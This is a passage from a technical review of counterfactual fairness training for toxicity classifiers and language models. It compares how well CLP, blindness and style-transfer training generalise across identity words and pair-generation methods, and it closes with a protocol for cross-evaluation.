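Dorner and colleagues report this pattern but don't test what causes it. One plausible explanation is that style transfer changes more of the words that reveal which group a text is about. A rewrite may change "Christians" to "Jews" and "church" to "temple", and CLP then penalises the classifier for reacting to either change. A classifier trained only on swaps of listed words can keep reacting to "church" and "temple".

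A model can treat rewrites alike without treating swaps alike. For example, changing "Christians" to "Jews" might raise the logit by 2 while changing "church" to "temple" lowers it by 2. A rewrite that makes both changes would then leave the logit unchanged, but swapping only the group name would raise it by 2. These effects are unlikely to cancel across thousands of pairs with different words, which may be why training on rewrites also helped with swaps.

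Dorner and colleagues found more evidence that word lists miss something when they censored every word on both lists, a form of the blindness method. Agreement rose above 99% on both replacement sets, but only to 89.3% on style-transfer pairs, where censoring removed 54% of the disagreements. Much of the remaining disagreement must come from text that neither list covers.

Training on style transfer may also make a classifier less sensitive to all differences between comments, but this could explain at most part of the result. Lower sensitivity would tend to raise agreement on any pair, and the style-transfer classifier's balanced accuracy was 85.9%, about a point below the word-replacement classifiers. But with λ raised to 125, the 50-word and 110-word classifiers fell to balanced accuracies of 82.5% and 81.8%, and still agreed on only 90.9% and 92.5% of style-transfer pairs. The style-transfer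 classifier with λ = 5 was more accurate than both and agreed on 95.4%. A stronger penalty is therefore a poor substitute for more varied pairs.

The 110-word and style-transfer pairs cover the same groups, and Dorner and colleagues used the same group classifier to discard failed edits from both. They didn't apply that check to the 50-word pairs, which also include ages and nationalities. These differences may be why the fairness gains from style transfer carried over slightly better to the 110-word pairs than to the 50-word pairs.

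Some style-transfer pairs shouldn't get equal labels. When a rewrite turns "Christian nation" into "white racist nation", a classifier may be right to label the two comments differently. Style transfer also changes more words, and rewording alone can change a label. Some of the 50-word classifier's 13.7% disagreement is therefore reasonable, and part of the style-transfer classifier's advantage may come from having learned to ignore differences that matter.

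### Words left out of training

Garg and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer, from some identity words to others. They randomly split the list's 47 single words into 35 for training and 12 for testing, and added the three two-word terms to the evaluation. The table shows the counterfactual token fairness gap (CTF gap), averaged over ten training runs. This gap is the average difference in score between a comment and its variants.

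| Method | Non-toxic, training words | Non-toxic, held-out words | Toxic, training words | Toxic, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
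| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.068 |

On non-toxic comments, the strongest CLP penalty cut the gap by 99% for training words, from 0.140 to 0.002, but by only 16% for held-out words, from 0.091 to 0.076. Results on training words were also a poor guide to results on held-out words. Raising λ from 0.05 to 1 reduced the gap on training words tenfold, while the gap on held-out words rose from 0.078 to 0.084. The paper gives no margins of error, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

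Blindness can even widen the gap between groups. "Christian" was one of the held-out words, so the program left it in place while replacing "Jewish" with the placeholder. Under ordinary training, "Some people are Jewish" scored 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.04. With blindness, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference almost doubled, from 0.24 to 0.45. With CLP at λ = 5, the scores were 0.13 and 0.14. CLP had lowered the training words to roughly the score of an ordinary harmless word, and "Christian" happened to score about that already.

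The weak transfer is probably due to how these small networks represent words. In the CLP model with λ = 5, the average cosine similarity between identity words was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary model. The penalty makes the representations of paired words more similar, but doesn't directly affect words that never appear in a pair. Garg and colleagues measured these similarities but didn't test whether they explain the held-out results. A model such as RoBERTa may generalise better because it has already learned that "Hindu" and "Muslim" occur in similar contexts. Dorner and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because their two word lists overlap.

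Yurochkin and Sun expected their method, SenSeI, to do better on identity words not seen in training, because it searches the space of embeddings instead of swapping listed words. In each of ten runs on toxic comments, they trained with a random 25 of the 50 identity words and tested with all 50. Prediction consistency, the share of comments whose label is the same for every variant, was 0.621 with ordinary training, 0.763 with CLP and 0.773 with SenSeI. The difference of 0.010 between CLP and SenSeI is smaller than their reported margins of 0.048 and 0.043, so it is no evidence that SenSeI is better. SenSeI's balanced accuracy was slightly lower than CLP's, at 0.791 against 0.795.

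This test also mixes words used in training with new ones. Its 50 words form 1,225 pairs. Training used 25 of the words, so 300 pairs consist of two training words, 625 of one training word and one new word, and 300 of two new words. Yurochkin and Sun don't report separate results for the three groups, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gain extended to new words. Nearly a quarter of comments still changed label under at least one swap.

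In their biography experiment, the cues changed less between training and testing. They say the training pairs swapped gendered pronouns, while the test also swapped titles such as "Mr" and replaced the person's name. SenSeI still raised consistency by 3.5 points. Some of the gain may have carried over to names, but without a test on names alone we can't tell how much.

### Equality where it is not wanted

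Training can also affect pairs that a developer meant to leave alone. Garg and colleagues deliberately applied one version of CLP only to non-toxic comments, yet it also cut the gap on toxic comments by 88%, from 0.241 to 0.029. They hoped the effect would extend to new words, but on non-toxic comments with held-out words the gap was 0.095, compared with 0.091 under ordinary training. One would expect both results if training makes particular words interchangeable wherever they occur.

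Some of this spread is welcome, because some toxic pairs should get equal scores. But it also covers insults that depend on which group is named. Of the 83 toxic comments that the strongest CLP model newly missed, 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals. A smaller CTF gap on toxic comments therefore doesn't show whether the model handles them better or worse.

Dorner and colleagues found a related drawback when they compared how well their classifiers handled comments about different groups. For each pair of groups, they calculated the difference in the share of toxic comments the classifiers caught and in the share of non-toxic comments the classifiers let through.

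| Training pairs | Toxic caught, average gap | Toxic caught, largest gap | Non-toxic passed, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 points | 13.6 points | 20.9 points |
| 50 words | 5.4 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| 110 words | 11.2 | 34.7 | 10.8 |
| Full pool | 15.7 | 56.3 | 6.1 |
| Full pool, filtered | 11.1 | 34.5 | 10.0 |

The full pool transferred well to every kind of pair, and its classifier treated harmless comments about different groups much more evenly, but it caught abuse much less evenly. The largest gap was 56 points, which could mean catching 90% of the toxic comments about one group and 34% of those about another. The paper gives no margins of error for these gaps, and the largest one may involve a group with few toxic comments. Still, the averages show the same trade-off, which would not have been visible from pair agreement alone.

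Training can also make the treatment of toxic text less equal. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) measured the CTF gap on short templates such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a word for a group. Classifiers trained with counterfactual data became fairer on the non-toxic templates but less fair on the toxic ones. A call to destroy a group is hateful whichever group it names, so the larger gap is a failure. Garg and colleagues' classifiers became fairer on toxic comments, so developers have to measure the effect rather than assume its direction.

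### Pairs that people had judged

The cross-evaluation counts every disagreement as a fault, even on pairs that don't deserve equal treatment. Dorner and colleagues addressed this by testing some of their classifiers on the 500 pairs that crowdworkers had judged. Majorities favoured equal treatment for about 394 of them, and the results below cover only those. The last column converts the agreement rates into approximate numbers of pairs.

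| Training pairs | Balanced accuracy | Agreement | Pairs given different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 71 |
| 50 words | 87.1 | 92.8 ± 0.9 | 28 |
| 110 words | 87.2 | 95.8 ± 0.9 | 17 |
| Full pool | 85.9 | 96.5 ± 1.4 | 14 |
| Full pool, filtered | 85.9 | 97.4 ± 1.1 | 10 |

The differences between classifiers were much smaller on the pairs that people had approved. On those pairs, the full-pool classifier led the 50-word classifier by 3.7 points and the 110-word classifier by 0.7, compared with 8.4 and 2.8 on unchecked pairs from the full pool. Some of the word-replacement classifiers' apparent failures were therefore probably on pairs that didn't need equal labels.

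The confidence intervals of the last three rows overlap, though the 50-word classifier scores clearly lower. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs. The difference between 95.8% and 96.5% is about three pairs out of 394, and another sample of pairs could reverse it. The full-pool classifiers also had an advantage, because their training pairs came from the same mix of methods as the test pairs. On the approved pairs from the main crowdworker study, the scores of the four trained classifiers were even closer together, ranging from 95.2% to 97.1%.

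Dorner and colleagues didn't report results on these sets for the classifier trained only on style transfer. So the best evidence that fairness gains from style transfer carry over to word replacement, but not the reverse, comes from pairs that nobody checked.

The filtered version of the pool leaves out the 11.5% of pairs that a second classifier, trained on crowdworkers' answers, predicted didn't deserve equal treatment. Filtering made no clear difference to accuracy or agreement. Dorner and colleagues suggest this is because the filter misses most of the bad pairs and most pairs in the pool are good. Filtering did reduce the average gap in catching toxic comments from 15.7 to 11.1 points, which may be a real benefit.

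A more accurate filter could help more. In a simulation, Dorner and colleagues used an artificial rule that counted only word-replacement pairs as similar. Perfect filtering under this rule raised balanced accuracy from 85.6% to 87.5% and left agreement on the similar pairs at 98.2%. When they instead counted every swap within a category, such as one religion for another, as similar, perfect filtering raised accuracy by a point but lowered agreement by about a point.

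They also added 10,000 deliberately bad pairs to the pool, each matching a random toxic comment with a random non-toxic one. As a result, about 9% of the training pairs were comments with opposite labels that the model was trained to treat alike. Balanced accuracy fell from 85.9% to 71.1%, and filtering raised it to 79.3%. The margin on the 71.1% is ±17.4 points, so training probably collapsed in some of the five runs but not in others. The filter's task was also fairly easy, because a pair of unrelated comments is much easier to spot than an asymmetric counterfactual.

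Agreement on the human-approved pairs was 97.8% with the bad pairs and 98.7% after filtering, higher than for any classifier trained with the same penalty on the ordinary pool. The damaged classifiers would therefore have ranked highest if agreement were the only measure.

### Tests on newer language models

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that repeats Dorner and colleagues' cross-evaluation on a current language model. Recent studies instead test whether reducing bias for one group or on one benchmark also reduces it for other groups or on other benchmarks, and their results conflict.

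Some studies report that gains carry over. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B to reduce gender bias also reduced other kinds of bias that the training did not cover. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) trained models only on questions about socio-economic situations and found smaller gaps on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two broader tests of stereotypes.

Other studies found that reducing one bias can make others worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reduce gender bias and measured nine attributes before and after. Overall results improved, but when the question didn't contain enough information to answer, bias got worse for physical appearance in all three models, and also for sexual orientation and disability. A study that reports only an overall improvement could therefore miss similar harm. *No Free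 Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models and found that reducing one of gender, profession, religious or racial bias often made another worse. These methods steer, edit or prompt an already trained model, so they are not direct tests of training on pairs.

The same training can improve a model on one fairness benchmark and worsen it on another. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) trained six open models on StereoSet, where each example has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. They then tested the models on BBQ's ambiguous questions and on FairMT-Bench, a set of longer conversations. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the anti-stereotypical continuation, improved only one model on BBQ, by 0.1 points, but five on FairMT-Bench. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer that continuation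 to the stereotypical one, improved four models on BBQ and all six on FairMT-Bench. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on BBQ from 50.3% to 45.9% but raised its score on FairMT-Bench from 79.9% to 83.3%.

However, their BBQ score doesn't measure equal treatment. In one question, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to answer who is productive. Both "can't tell" and "the person who uses a wheelchair" count as free of bias. A model that always favoured the person who uses a wheelchair would get full marks while treating the two people unequally, and the StereoSet training rewards that kind of answer.

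Fairness scores can also rise while a model loses ability, as in the experiment with bad pairs. Xu, He and colleagues trained a copy of a model to be biased, then subtracted the resulting change from the original. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on BBQ from 52% to 83%, but lowered its accuracy on a reading comprehension test from 85% to 63%.

Prompts that ask a model to avoid bias don't reliably carry over either. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), asking Llama 3 8B to revise its first answer weakened the influence of its underlying biases for physical appearance and nationality, strengthened it for sexual orientation, and left it about the same for age, religion and socio-economic status.

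Demir and colleagues came closest to the cross-evaluation. They trained a chatbot on part of their own dataset of pairs and tested it on the held-out part and on other researchers' benchmarks. The forced-choice and open-ended tests ranked the training methods differently. The best setting for a single method also depended on the test. Doubling α, the strength of the fairness correction, from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions but lowered the scores for open-ended answers. They restricted every benchmark to the two comparisons used in training, female with male and black with white, so their results don't show whether the gains would extend to other groups, such as Muslims or disabled people.

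### A protocol for cross-evaluation

A developer can find out how far a fairness gain carries over by building the test sets before training begins.

1. **Split the source texts first.** All variants of a text should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise a classifier may have trained on a near copy of a test comment. Demir and colleagues kept every prompt from the same original conversation together for this reason.
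2. **Hold out words.** Train with a random half of the identity words, repeat with other random halves, and report three results separately: pairs of two training words, pairs of one training word and one new word, and pairs of two new words. It is also worth leaving out a whole category, such as disability, since a random split usually leaves some words from every category in training.
3. **Hold out a generation method.** With pairs from word replacement, style transfer and a current language model, train on two methods, test on the third, and rotate. The two word lists in Dorner and colleagues' study should count as one method for this purpose.
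4. **Have people check a separate test set.** It should contain equal numbers of pairs from each method, so that no classifier benefits from the mix. With 400 approved pairs, an agreement rate of 97% has a sampling margin of about 1.7 points either way, which is too wide to separate the best classifiers in the study. With 4,000 the margin is about 0.5.
5. **Include pairs that should differ.** For "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", equal labels count as an error, and so does a higher score for the harmless sentence. Without such pairs, a classifier that ignores every identity word gets the best possible result.
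6. **Report accuracy beside fairness.** This means balanced accuracy, along with the shares of toxic comments caught and non-toxic comments passed for each group. Training each method with several values of λ makes it possible to compare methods at the same accuracy.
7. **Choose settings without the held-out tests.** If the developer picks λ because it gives the best result on style-transfer pairs, those pairs no longer show how the classifier would do on an unfamiliar method.
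8. **Publish the whole grid.** It should include the classifier with ordinary training, the variation between runs, and the rate at which plain paraphrases change the label. An average over test sets would hide a result like the 50-word classifier's 86.3% on style-transfer pairs.

A developer who has already trained a classifier on word replacements can start with the third step. They can run the classifier on a few thousand rewritten pairs without retraining it. People can then read the pairs whose two texts get different labels and decide which differences are faults.
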